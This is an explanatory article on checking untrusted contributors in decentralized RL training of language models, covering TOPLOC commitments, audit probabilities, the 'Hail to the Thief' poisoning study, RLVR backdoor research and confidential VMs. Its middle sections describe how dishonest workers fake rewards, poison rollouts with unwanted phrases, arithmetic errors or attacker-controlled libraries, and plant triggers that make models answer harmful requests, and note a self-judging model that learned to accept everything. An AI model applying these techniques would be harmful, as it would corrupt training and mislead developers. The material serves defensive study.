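OpenAI controlled the machines its agents ran on, so it could rebuild servers, change network rules and stop runs. In May 2025, Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on rollouts from machines that anyone could connect. Prime Intellect couldn't control those machines, so it checked the work they sent back.

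### Trainer, workers and validators

The trainer ran on a trusted cluster. Contributors' machines, called inference workers, generated the rollouts, and trusted *validators* checked them before the trainer used them. Generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model, so contributors could do most of the work. They could take part with a machine that had four consumer graphics cards. Each step used 16 rollouts of each of 256 tasks, for a total of 4,096, as in the example.

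Every worker needed a fresh 62 GB copy of the weights. Shardcast cut the file into pieces and sent them through relay servers, so workers could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Distributing the weights took 14 minutes on average. Each worker then computed a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, and compared it with the trainer's, because a worker that used corrupted weights risked a penalty. Workers did not pass weights to each other, since that would have revealed their network addresses and let them attack one another.

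To avoid waiting for each download, workers wrote rollouts with weights that were at least two steps old. In a test on a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not hurt the reward. Newer methods shorten the download. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights don't change in a typical RL step at the precision workers use. Sending only the changes shrank the files by a factor of over 100. At INTELLECT-2's average speed, a reduction of that size would cut the download from 14 minutes to about 8 seconds.

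### Where the code ran

About 26,000 of the 285,000 training tasks were Python problems, and the rest were mathematics. According to the *INTELLECT-2* paper, the inference workers ran the model's programs against unit tests, with a sandbox and some code cleaning. The workers also computed the rewards, according to the *INTELLECT-2* launch post. The same contributor's machine therefore wrote the program, ran it and reported the result.

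Prime Intellect considered the sandbox sufficient for simple algorithm problems but said that harder tasks, such as those needing access to files, would require stronger isolation. If the isolation fails, the contributor bears the risk. Prime Intellect's worker software also had direct access to Docker, the program that starts containers, and a task's container could send requests to the worker software, such as to upload files. The worker software is therefore a supporting service that escaped code might misuse, like OpenAI's package server.

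The validators were supposed to protect the developer, but the paper describes no step in which they rerun the tests. Their only check on the reported reward is that it falls within a permitted range. A coding task earns 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, so a false 1 is in range. A worker could honestly generate a wrong program, report that it passed, and get through every check in the paper.

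### How TOPLOC checks the text

What the validators do check closely is whether the worker used the right model or secretly switched to a cheaper one.

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called the final hidden state, from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, produces different numbers. *TOPLOC* uses them as follows:

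1. After every 32 tokens, the worker selects the 128 largest values in the hidden state. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the tests, the full list has 4,096.
2. The worker finds a polynomial that passes through those 128 points, each made up of a position in the list and the value there. It keeps only the polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, plus two more bytes needed to decode them. Storing positions and values directly would take six bytes per point.
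3. It uploads the resulting 258 bytes with the rollout. This is a *commitment*, because the worker can't later change its account of what it computed.
4. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, selects the 128 largest values, and compares them with the values the polynomial gives at the same positions.

The comparison has to be approximate because two machines rarely get identical numbers, even when both do the work correctly. Computers round after each operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if one bit of the data changes, so comparing fingerprints would reject correct work.

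Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so TOPLOC uses only the largest. A floating-point number has an *exponent*, which sets its rough size, and a *mantissa*, which holds its digits. In a test with 2,000 queries, the exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

The validator rejects a commitment if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Across different GPUs and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. Changing the prompt produced at least 67 differences, even when the change was only a short instruction, and using another model produced at least 125. With gaps this wide, TOPLOC made no errors in its tests, but the team chose the thresholds after seeing some of the same results. The tests are therefore better evidence that the gap exists than that the error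 rate is zero.

Checking is faster than generating because the validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens together. A worker must produce tokens one at a time, and its GPU spends much of that time reading weights from memory. In INTELLECT-2, checking was up to 100 times faster than generation, and producing the commitments slowed workers by only about 1%.

The method establishes which model processed the text, but not which model wrote it. This is a serious gap because a worker could write the text with a small model, run it once through the large one, and submit a valid commitment. Subtle changes, such as light extra training or a small edit to the prompt, are also harder to detect.

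### The other checks

INTELLECT-2's validators added several simpler checks, partly to close that gap.

| What the validator checks | Cheating it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The tasks match a seed computed from the worker's address, the step and its number of submissions | Choosing easy tasks or reusing old answers |
| The text reaches the maximum length or ends with a stop token of probability above 0.1 | Stopping early to save computing |
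| The probabilities of the chosen tokens follow the expected pattern | Writing the text with a smaller model |
| Rewards and other reported numbers are within set limits | Absurd values |
| The file has the correct format | Crashing the trainer |

The probability check works because a model usually generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability. When a smaller model has written the text, the large model assigns many of the tokens a very low probability, so a second cluster of probabilities appears near zero.

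These checks control which tasks a worker gets, but they don't stop it from choosing which attempts to submit. A worker could generate forty honest rollouts of a task and submit only the sixteen its operator preferred, and each one would look normal. This takes extra computing, so it would appeal to a saboteur rather than to someone trying to save money.

### Error rates in SYNTHETIC-2

Two months later, Prime Intellect used an improved version of TOPLOC to produce a dataset of four million reasoning examples. Contributors supplied 1,253 GPUs. Some of the models were too large for one machine, so each machine in a group held one part. The validators checked the group's final output first. If it failed, they replayed the parts one by one to find the first machine at fault. The new version also checked how workers randomly chose tokens.

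Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 false rejections in about four million samples, or 0.000925%. Checking the text took a median of 25 times less computation than generating it again.

If validators checked every rollout at that error rate, a machine submitting 256 rollouts a step would face a false rejection about once in 420 steps, or roughly once a week at the example's pace. False rejections matter to contributors because INTELLECT-2 removed a worker after a rejected file. The rate doesn't measure how many cheaters got through, which is harder to determine because successful cheats look like honest work.

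### The chance of catching a cheat

Validators don't need to check every rollout. Suppose they audit a randomly chosen share *q* of a worker's rollouts, and *k* of the rollouts are false. Each false rollout goes unchecked with probability 1 − q, so all of them go unchecked with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 5% and k = 60, that is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

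| False rollouts | Audit 1% | Audit 5% | Audit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% | 97% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a 5% audit rate, a worker that fakes all 256 of its rollouts in a step is almost certain to be caught. If it fakes only one passing result per step, the chance of catching it would take 60 steps, or 25 hours in the example, to reach 95%. By then it would have distorted dozens of updates.

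The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The worker can't predict which rollouts the validator will audit. It must commit to its work before the validator chooses.
- The validator chooses each rollout independently. If it instead audits 5% of files, a worker that puts all 60 false rollouts in one file has a 95% chance of escaping.
- An audit always recognizes a false rollout. If it recognizes only a share *d* of them, q becomes q × d.
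- All the false rollouts count against the same worker.

The third assumption matters most for code. TOPLOC does not examine test results, so d is essentially zero for an invented pass. Auditing every rollout with TOPLOC would therefore catch essentially none of these false rewards.

### Penalties and new identities

Catching a cheat deters others only if the cheater loses something. INTELLECT-2 evicted workers that submitted rejected files and "slashed" them, which usually means taking money or credit they had put up as security. If faking one rollout saves an amount *s* and the probability of being caught is *q*, the penalty must exceed *s*/*q* to make cheating unprofitable on average. At a 5% audit rate, that is 20 times the saving.

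A ban does little to deter cheating if the owner can return under a new name. Suppose someone creates 60 identities and submits one false rollout from each. The chance that validators catch at least one is still 95%, but on average they catch only three, and the other 57 remain active. New identities also weaken INTELLECT-2's task check, because each new address gets a different selection of tasks.

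One remedy is to require a deposit before a machine can work. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains that do useful machine-learning work, does this and also uses the deposits to assign participants to working or checking, so nobody can choose to check their own work. Another remedy is to screen machines before they join. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training a model from scratch across the internet, an admission service checks that each newcomer runs an unmodified version of the software. But an owner who controls the machine could change the software afterwards, unless the hardware itself certifies what is running, which is the purpose of attestation.

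### How grail-v0 pays and checks its workers

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system that handles identity differently. The system runs on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Bittensor divides its work among subnets and limits each to 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

The system scores each worker by the fourth power of its share of the valid rollouts. A worker with a 20% share scores 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. If its owner splits it into two workers with 10% each, their combined score is only 0.0002, an eighth as much. This deters splitting by anyone who wants to be paid, but not by a saboteur who doesn't care about payment. The formula also favors large operators. The busiest worker produced more than 7,000 rollouts in a six-minute window, compared with about 128 for the standard software on one A100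 GPU.

The commitments are smaller than TOPLOC's. For each token that the validator may check, the worker sends four bytes computed from the 32 largest hidden values and a set of random multipliers. The validator checks 16 tokens per rollout. A worker has about a 0.16% chance of guessing an acceptable value for one token, so guessing all 16 is practically impossible.

Instead of guessing, some real cheaters wrote the text with a smaller model and used the correct model only for the commitment. TOPLOC has the same gap. Others put hints or answers in the first few tokens, so the model no longer had to work out the problem in the rest of the rollout. Templar Research responded by checking the least likely tokens, both over the whole text and near its beginning. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this check, so validators ban a worker for failing it only when many of its sampled rollouts fail. They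 ban a worker immediately for a bad commitment. Either ban lasts about two hours.

Unlike INTELLECT-2's validators, those in grail-v0 recalculate the reward and compare it with the one the worker reported. This fixes the largest weakness in INTELLECT-2, at least for the rollouts they sample. But INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that had already passed validation, while grail-v0's validators check rollouts after training has begun to use them, so a false reward can affect one window of training before they find it.

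The first grail experiment used mathematics problems, where calculating a reward just means comparing answers. For code, the validator has to run the program.

### Systems that run code

Several decentralized systems have since moved towards code. Miahi and Belilovsky's live test of grail includes short programming problems, with rewards based on how many tests pass. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI TGIF #27* reports that grail is also moving into verifying kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026) describes CodeZero, a cooperative coding environment that anyone can join, from the company Gensyn.

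*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a central trainer with rollout workers spread across the internet. The workers compute the rewards, and the system does not check them; it rejects only results in the wrong format. The main experiments use mathematics. The system is meant for cheap rented machines rather than anonymous volunteers, but rented machines can also return false results.

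### Running the code again

The direct way to check a test result is *re-execution*, which means running the same program on the same tests and comparing the outcomes. In the example, a 5% audit covers about 205 programs and 3,072 test runs per step.

Unlike a TOPLOC check, re-running a test takes as long as the original run. This hardly matters for short programs, because generating the rollouts takes most of the computing. A developer could run all 4,096 programs on its own CPUs and ignore the rewards the workers report, so the workers would never need the hidden tests. For agents that work in large repositories, grading takes more computing, which makes auditing only a sample more attractive.

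Like the workers, the validator has to run AI-written code safely, but its risk is greater because the stranger who submitted a program may have altered it to attack the validator. The validator therefore needs a sandbox at least as strong as the workers'.

Honest results can differ too. If 3% of them fail to match, as in Amazon's test of reference patches, a machine that runs 256 programs per step and has 5% of them audited has about a one-in-three chance of at least one mismatch each step. Removing workers at the first mismatch, as INTELLECT-2 did for rejected files, would soon remove nearly all the honest ones. Amazon deliberately varied the conditions, so identical sandboxes should produce fewer mismatches. Even so, a validator should repeat a disputed test several times and look for a pattern before penalizing anyone.

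Gensyn tries to remove this uncertainty from model training. *HadAgent* (2026) describes Gensyn's method as making the calculations identical down to the last bit, with a procedure for settling disputes. Identical results are harder to get from test programs, because they may depend on the clock, the network or the order in which threads run.

### What checking can't protect

Re-running a program can confirm that it passed its tests, but not that it is good training material, because a dishonest worker may submit harmful code that passes.

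These checks also don't prevent a machine's owner from copying the weights and tests. The owner can copy them and still return perfect results, so an audit would find nothing. Splitting a model between machines, as in SYNTHETIC-2, gives each owner only a part, but one owner with several machines might collect the rest.

Prime Intellect lost little this way because it published INTELLECT-2's weights, tasks and code anyway. A developer with a private model or private repositories can't accept the same exposure, and a penalty after a leak doesn't make the material secret again.

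## "Hail to the Thief": poisoned rollouts from dishonest workers

Even if validators re-ran every program, a dishonest worker could add something unwanted to a solution that passes. Training would then reinforce the addition along with the solution.

In November 2025, Blagoev and colleagues published what they believe is the first study of such attacks on GRPO training shared between independent machines. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, the company behind the CodeZero environment, so they were testing a weakness in the kind of system their employer builds.

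### Two ways to divide the work

Each machine in the study, called a node, trains its own model. Each node writes rollouts, sends them to the others as text, and computes all the rewards itself. A dishonest node therefore can't report a false reward and can only choose what text to send.

In *vertical* training, each node picks its own prompts and writes every rollout for them. In *horizontal* training, each node writes some of the rollouts for every prompt. If four nodes shared the 256 tasks in the example, each would write all sixteen rollouts for 64 tasks in vertical training, or four rollouts for each of the 256 tasks in horizontal training.

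The threat model allows dishonest nodes to work together. They have the reward function and the answers or tests that every node holds, plus worked solutions to the tasks. They aim to make the honest models pick up an unwanted behavior while still earning rewards.

### One reward for the whole text

For example, a task in horizontal training might have sixteen rollouts. A dishonest node writes four correct programs and adds the same unrelated line to each. The honest nodes write the other twelve, and three of those pass.

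| Rollouts | Number | Contain the extra line | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 4 | Yes | 1 | +0.56 |
| Honest, passing | 3 | No | 1 | +0.56 |
| Honest, failing | 9 | No | 0 | −0.44 |

The average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44. GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so the extra line receives the same +0.56 as the code that solved the task, although the tests checked only that code. The advantages of the four rollouts with the line add up to +2.25, and those of the other twelve add up to −2.25. The update therefore favors the line as if it had helped the programs pass.

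For GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation, *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the advantage of a passing rollout as √((n − K)/K), where K of the n rollouts pass. Here that is √(9/7), or about 1.13. The advantage would fall to 0.26 if eleven of the twelve honest programs passed, and to zero if all twelve did. It would rise to 1.73 if none of them passed.

Poisoned rollouts thus have the most influence on tasks that the honest models usually fail. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, GRPO has very few successful rollouts to learn from, often just one. A dishonest node could supply that rollout. Developers can't avoid this by choosing easy tasks, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves.

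The influence of poisoned rollouts also depends on their share of the group. If a share p is poisoned and the other rollouts all fail, the poisoned rollouts' combined influence is p × √((1 − p)/p) = √(p(1 − p)). This is highest when half the group is poisoned, but at one fifth it is still 80% of the maximum. A vertical node generates the whole group, so it also controls the rollouts that its poisoned ones are compared with.

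### What the four attacks achieved

The main experiments used four nodes, one of them dishonest, so 25% of the rollouts came from the attacker. Each step had 32 prompts, with 12 rollouts per prompt. Training lasted 100 steps, and Blagoev and colleagues averaged the results over five runs.

For mathematics, "Hail to the Thief" trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. For code, it trained the Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size to answer mathematics questions by writing short Python programs. A program earned the reward if it printed the right answer.

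| What the honest models learned | Setting | Success within 100 steps | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an unrelated phrase in their reasoning | Horizontal | Almost 100%, after about 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To make a particular arithmetic mistake | Vertical | About 90% | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after step 50 |
| To use a library that an attacker could control | Horizontal | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
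| To write needlessly long reasoning | Vertical | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The code attack has the lowest success rate, but the rate understates the danger. The honest models sometimes imported the attacker's library without using it, or tried to use functions it didn't have, and Blagoev and colleagues counted both as failed attacks. Importing a library in Python runs code from it, so some of these failed attacks would still have exposed whoever ran the program.

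The honest models' rewards also fell noticeably during the code attack, which might alert a developer. Blagoev and colleagues don't know why this happened. The arithmetic attack made the honest models do much worse on new questions that involved the affected calculation.

Reducing the attacker's share protected horizontal training much better than vertical training. At very low shares, the phrase attack failed in horizontal training, while the arithmetic attack worked almost as well as before in vertical training. This is a good reason to have several independent workers answer each task, although doing so helps less if one person can register many workers.

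Blagoev and colleagues tested two attacks with the correct answers hidden from the nodes, and hiding them did not help. The dishonest nodes generated several solutions and treated the most common answer as correct. Keeping tests secret therefore gives little protection on tasks the attacker can solve.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. These are still small models on fairly simple tasks. We can't tell from the success rates how quickly a model the size of INTELLECT-2 would learn the same behavior, but the way GRPO assigns advantages doesn't depend on model size.

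### Checking the probabilities of the tokens

If all nodes have the same model, an honest node can run a received rollout through its own copy and check how likely the model was to write each token. In the study, the models always chose from their 50 most likely tokens, so a token outside those 50 can't have come from the model.

This check takes little compute for the same reason TOPLOC's does. It stopped the inserted phrase and the attacker's library, which the model was unlikely to write by itself. It missed the arithmetic mistake because a wrong digit can easily be among the 50 most likely tokens. Once training begins to reinforce that digit, it becomes more likely and even harder to detect.

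The check can't stop the length attack, because the trained model did write the text. The dishonest node used the model to generate 80 answers to each question and sent the longest that earned full reward. INTELLECT-2's validators can't detect this kind of selection either.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which every node's random seed is public and all machines calculate identically down to the last bit. Another node could then confirm that a rollout was exactly what the model should have produced. They didn't build this version, and it would also need the seed to determine which rollouts a node submits. Otherwise the node could still generate many rollouts and choose which to submit.

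None of these checks works if nodes train different models, since an honest rollout from one may look very unlikely to another.

### Filtering with a judge model

The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge, which reads each rollout, writes a criticism of it and decides whether it is acceptable. A rejected rollout has its reward set to 0. Suppose the judge rejects all four poisoned programs in the earlier group and one of the three correct honest ones. The two remaining passes each get an advantage of +0.88, while the poisoned programs and the rejected honest program each get −0.13.

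Such mistakes were common. Blagoev and colleagues gave several Qwen2.5 judges 100 poisoned solutions of each of two kinds, along with correct solutions from GSM8K. The table shows how often the judges accepted each kind.

| Judge | Arithmetic mistake | Inserted phrase | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with criticism | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, decision only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
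| 7 billion, with criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, with criticism | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that was best at catching poisoned solutions rejected a quarter of the correct ones. The largest judge accepted nearly all the correct solutions but missed more than a third of the inserted phrases, often because its criticism didn't mention them. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14-billion-parameter judge is enough for training models of any size. I doubt this, because judging a change to a large code repository takes much more understanding than judging a school word problem.

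Even a low miss rate can do harm. If a vertical node poisons all twelve rollouts for a prompt and the judge has a 1.54% chance of missing each one, there is a 17% chance that at least one gets through. If only one does, it is compared with eleven failures and receives a large advantage. If the judge rejects all twelve, every advantage is zero and the model does not learn to avoid the mistake. This could help explain why the arithmetic attack succeeded for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it.

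Having a judge write a criticism of every rollout takes a lot of compute. The judge in the training experiments was more than nine times the size of the models it protected, and in the example it would have to read 4,096 programs per step. Blagoev and colleagues tried using the model being trained as its own judge, but it learned to accept everything because it earned rewards for solving problems and not for rejecting bad solutions.

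The judge missed the length attack because a long, correct explanation isn't obviously malicious. A limit on length reduces the harm, but it may also cut off reasoning that a hard task needs.

In the abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Blagoev and colleagues say the defences prevent every attack except the one on length. Their results support this only for the judge, and only if the first 50 steps of the arithmetic attack are excluded. They did not test either defence against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys many published attacks on judge models that a determined attacker could try.

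### Stronger tests in 2026

An honest worker can also produce poisoned rollouts if someone has tampered with the training prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the prompts and left the verifier unchanged. Their aim was to create a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Their trigger made the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

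Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on coding tasks and found that about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough to plant a backdoor. The model gave harmful answers to 76.3% of requests with the trigger, compared with 11.4% after clean training. Its coding score was slightly higher than after clean training, and without the trigger it behaved about as safely as the clean model, so a developer looking only at ordinary test scores would see nothing wrong.

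The model itself wrote the harmful text during training, so a check that the right model produced each rollout would pass. The defences that Guo and colleagues tried on the finished model reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. But the trigger was a long set of instructions, so a developer who inspected the training prompts would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, describe GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned human preference data, because it doesn't use any. They assume that the developer trusts the machines, and cite Blagoev and colleagues for the case where the developer doesn't. Results from Guo and colleagues show that trusted machines aren't enough if someone else can add training tasks.

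Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor during an early stage of training, and later training on clean data seemed to remove it. But in the larger models, a second attack at the later stage brought the backdoor back, even though that attack did almost nothing by itself. They didn't test GRPO, but an arithmetic mistake that a model seems to have unlearned might also be only dormant.

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study whether a steady flow of honest updates can overcome a backdoor without anyone repeating the outside machines' work. The phrase attack failed at very low shares, which is consistent with this idea, but the vertical results suggest that success depends on how the developer divides the tasks.

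Splitting a model between machines doesn't solve the problem either. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* describes an attack in which someone who controls only one part of a model during training plants a backdoor in the whole model.

Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active decentralized RL system that paid its contributors when they wrote their paper. grail now pays them, and Miahi and Belilovsky report using it with anonymous workers to train a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 774 programming tasks. Its validators' checks should make inserted text harder to submit, but they don't show that a rollout is harmless.

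### What a passing program can still do

A sandbox doesn't limit what the model learns from a program. Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker could keep a library harmless throughout training and add malicious code after the developer has released the model. Until then, a program that used the library would legitimately pass its tests, do nothing harmful in the sandbox, and give the same result each time a validator re-ran it.

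The harm can also reach other machines before release. Once the honest models learn to import the library, they write programs that run it in the honest workers' sandboxes and in the sandboxes of any validators that re-run the programs.

A fixed software image is a simple defence against this attack. If the image contains only packages that the developer has reviewed, and the sandbox can't download others, a program that depends on an unknown library will normally fail its tests and get no reward. The developer can also compare which libraries the model imports before and after training. Neither precaution catches harmful code that uses only ordinary libraries, such as a program that gives the right output but handles passwords carelessly.

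The safest arrangement is to let untrusted workers run programs but not write them. The developer's own machines generate the programs, rented machines test them and send back only the results, and the model trains on the developer's copy of each program. A worker could still misreport which programs passed, but it couldn't add code to the copies used for training. The developer would have to pay for the text generation, which takes most of the computing.

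## Two-Way Confidential VMs: protecting both sides in one design

Rerunning programs elsewhere exposes a worker's false reports, but it doesn't stop the worker's owner from copying the hidden tests. A *confidential VM* addresses both problems by preventing the host's software from reading or changing the VM's memory.

Researchers at Ghent University and the research institute imec published the Two-Way Confidential VM (2cVM) in June 2026. It adds a sandbox inside the confidential VM. The confidential VM stops the host from accessing the code and data, while the sandbox confines the code.

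### How the processor keeps the host out

On an ordinary computer, more privileged software can access everything less privileged software can. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* explains how AMD's SEV-SNP changes this. The hypervisor still controls when a VM runs and how much memory it gets. But each VM has its own random encryption key, which the processor uses to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the VM's private memory gets only encrypted bytes.

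Encryption doesn't prevent tampering. For example, the host could use a *replay attack* to make a failing program appear to pass its tests. Suppose one program passes and the VM records the pass in memory. The host could copy those encrypted bytes without understanding them, wait for the next program to fail, and put the old bytes back in the same place. The VM would then read a pass.

SEV-SNP prevents it with a *reverse map table*, which records the owner of each 4 KB page of memory. The processor checks the table before allowing a write, and software can't edit the table directly. The hypervisor can't write to a page once it has assigned that page to a VM. The table also records where the page belongs in the VM's memory, and the VM must accept each new page before using it, so the hypervisor can't secretly swap one page for another. As a result, a VM that reads a private page gets either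 the value it last wrote there or an error (AMD, 2020).

The VM needs some memory that the host can read, because its network and disk traffic goes through the host. The VM marks this memory as shared, and its software must encrypt confidential data before writing it there.

### Sending the hidden tests

A worker's owner could start an ordinary VM and claim it was confidential. The developer can check the claim using *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine loaded.

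Suppose the developer wants to send hidden tests to one of the sixteen rented machines in the example. The developer first prepares a VM image containing the operating system, the sandbox and the grading software. The image contains no secrets, because the host handles it before the protection starts. As the VM launches, a separate security processor on the AMD chip computes a *measurement*, a fingerprint of the initial code and data that would change if even one byte changed.

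The VM then generates a public-private key pair, and the developer sends the VM a random number. The VM requests an attestation report from the security processor. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware, and 64 bytes that the VM can choose. In 2cVM, those bytes are fingerprints of the random number and the public key. The security processor signs the report with a key that AMD has certified.

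The developer checks the signature, the measurement, the firmware versions and both fingerprints. The random number shows that the report is new. The fingerprint of the public key prevents the owner from attaching a different key to a genuine report.

The developer waits until these checks pass, then encrypts the tests with that public key and sends them. The host passes the encrypted file to the VM but can't open it, because the private key exists only in the VM's protected memory. The VM can also sign the test results with a private key, so an owner who changed a 0 to a 1 would invalidate the signature. This would prevent the faked passes that INTELLECT-2's validators couldn't detect.

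The launch measurement often covers only the firmware that starts the VM. The kernel and sandbox load later from a disk that the host provides. *Measured boot* extends the record to these later stages by having each stage record a fingerprint of the next before starting it. Thijsman and colleagues note that cloud providers don't always supply evidence for all of these stages. A developer might know that the VM is genuine without knowing whether it runs gVisor or an ordinary container.

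### What 2cVM adds

AMD's threat model treats the host's hypervisor, drivers and attached devices as potentially malicious and everything inside the VM as trusted. The VM boundary still protects the worker's machine, as it does with Firecracker. But a program inside the VM could read the hidden tests, alter the grader, or copy the tests into shared memory for the host to read.

2cVM confines such code with WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs originally designed for web browsers. Each WebAssembly *component* has its own memory and cannot access another component's. It can use files, clocks or the network only if the runtime, the software that runs it, provides access. A component must declare in advance every outside function it uses, and components exchange data only through declared functions.

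A document called the *Commitment Manifest* lists the participants, the components each one supplies, and the outside functions each component may use. It also specifies how the components connect, which data they may access, and who receives each output.

Software called the Attestation Agent enforces the manifest in three stages:

1. The agent accepts one manifest and refuses any other until the VM resets. It signs the manifest with the private key whose public half appears in the hardware report.
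2. Each participant checks the report and the manifest, then submits code or data. The agent quarantines each component and rejects it if it declares a function that the manifest doesn't permit.
3. When everything has arrived, the agent connects the components and runs them. It gives each participant only the outputs that the manifest assigns to them. All files stay in memory and disappear when the VM shuts down.

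The hardware attests to the agent's software and key but doesn't check the manifest. The participants rely on the agent to follow the manifest, so they need to be able to inspect the agent's code.

Thijsman and colleagues illustrate 2cVM with organizations that want to compute on shared data without revealing it to one another, such as hospitals combining patient records. They did not build it for RL, but the design could suit the RL example. The manifest would list two components, the model's program and the developer's grader. The grader would pass the program one test input at a time and compare each output with the expected answer. The program would never receive the answers, could not change the grader's memory, and would have no files or network. Only the grader could write a result, which only the developer could collect.

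Thijsman and colleagues assess 2cVM's security by reasoning through possible attacks and don't report attempting any. The prototype doesn't encrypt its connections or verify participants' identities. A host could read the tests as they arrived, so a developer would have to add encryption before using the prototype for anything private.

### The cost of two layers

Thijsman and colleagues ran three workloads on an AMD server. They compared native code with WebAssembly, and an ordinary VM with a confidential one. The table shows how much each layer slowed the workloads.

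| Workload | Confidential VM | WebAssembly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix arithmetic | 0.8% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Database inserts and random reads | About 3% | About 2× | About 2× |
| Database scans in order | About 3% | About 1.5× | About 1.5× |
| Image classification | 20.4% | 12.1% | 14.4% |

The fourth benchmark measured attestation. The hardware produced reports one at a time, at about 4.4 milliseconds each, so the last of ten simultaneous requests waited about 44 milliseconds. A developer who needs one report per machine would hardly notice the delay in a 25-minute training step.

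How much WebAssembly slows a program depends mostly on how the program uses memory. When a program reads memory in order, the processor can fetch data ahead of time, and WebAssembly caused no measurable loss of memory bandwidth. In a database lookup, each address may depend on the previous result, so the processor can't fetch ahead, and the work took about twice as long in WebAssembly. A test that only followed chains of dependent addresses was about 13 times slower than native code when the data was too large for the processor's caches. Python programs store much of their data as linked objects, so they may slow down more like the database than like matrix arithmetic, but Thijsman and colleagues didn't test Python.

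Thijsman and colleagues also conclude that the slowdowns from the two layers do not multiply. Their evidence comes mainly from image classification, where the confidential VM slowed native code by 20.4% but the WebAssembly version by only 2.0%. Together, the two layers slowed the task by 14.4%, whereas multiplying their separate slowdowns would have given about 35%.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. In the database tests, WebAssembly caused about the same proportional slowdown in both kinds of VM, as expected if the two slowdowns multiply. The total stayed close to 2× only because the confidential VM added little overhead. In the image test, the WebAssembly version ran faster than native code inside the confidential VM. Thijsman and colleagues suggest that the runtime already constrains execution and so absorbs the overhead of memory protection, but they did not isolate the cause.

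Native code can also use floating-point shortcuts that WebAssembly forbids. With those shortcuts, the native program finished the image test in 1.49 seconds inside the confidential VM, while WebAssembly took 2.75 seconds. However, WebAssembly's stricter arithmetic would help a validator check a program by re-running it, because results from honest machines would differ less often.

All three workloads kept their data in memory, so they avoided a known weakness of confidential VMs, slow disk and network access. Data for a disk or network has to pass through shared memory, which adds copying and encryption. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measured 273,000 small random reads a second in a confidential VM, 28% fewer than the 380,000 in an ordinary one. Random writes fell by 16%. This overhead would slow building a large repository much more than multiplying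 matrices.

Even so, these overheads are small compared with those of *fully homomorphic encryption*, which computes on data without decrypting it. Thijsman and colleagues say it is about 100,000 times slower than 2cVM for matrix arithmetic, although their table of overheads implies closer to 3,900 times. Either way, it is too slow for tens of thousands of test runs.

### Which coding tasks would fit?

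WebAssembly suits small functions well, such as those that sort a list or parse text, because they need only an input and a way to return their output. Rust and C have the best support, while support for higher-level languages is more limited or experimental. To test Python functions, a developer would need a Python interpreter that runs as WebAssembly.

2cVM would also need to handle many programs in succession. It currently waits for all the submissions in its manifest, runs them together, and needs a reset before it accepts another manifest. Bodea and colleagues found that a confidential VM takes about 18 seconds to boot. Booting one for each of a worker's 256 programs in turn would take 77 minutes, about three times as long as a training step. An RL version should therefore keep the VM running and give each program a new component under the same permissions.

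Repository tasks are a poor fit for 2cVM. The agent uses a shell, a compiler, a package manager and test tools, which constantly start other programs, but 2cVM requires the participants to choose all the components and connections before anything runs. Someone would also have to convert the tools to WebAssembly, along with every program the agent compiled. The component model also lets only one component in each arrangement have a given type of access, such as file access, although software exists to work around this.

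For such tasks, the confidential VM and the manifest remain useful, but the inner sandbox needs to run ordinary Linux software. Thijsman and colleagues suggest gVisor as a possible replacement.

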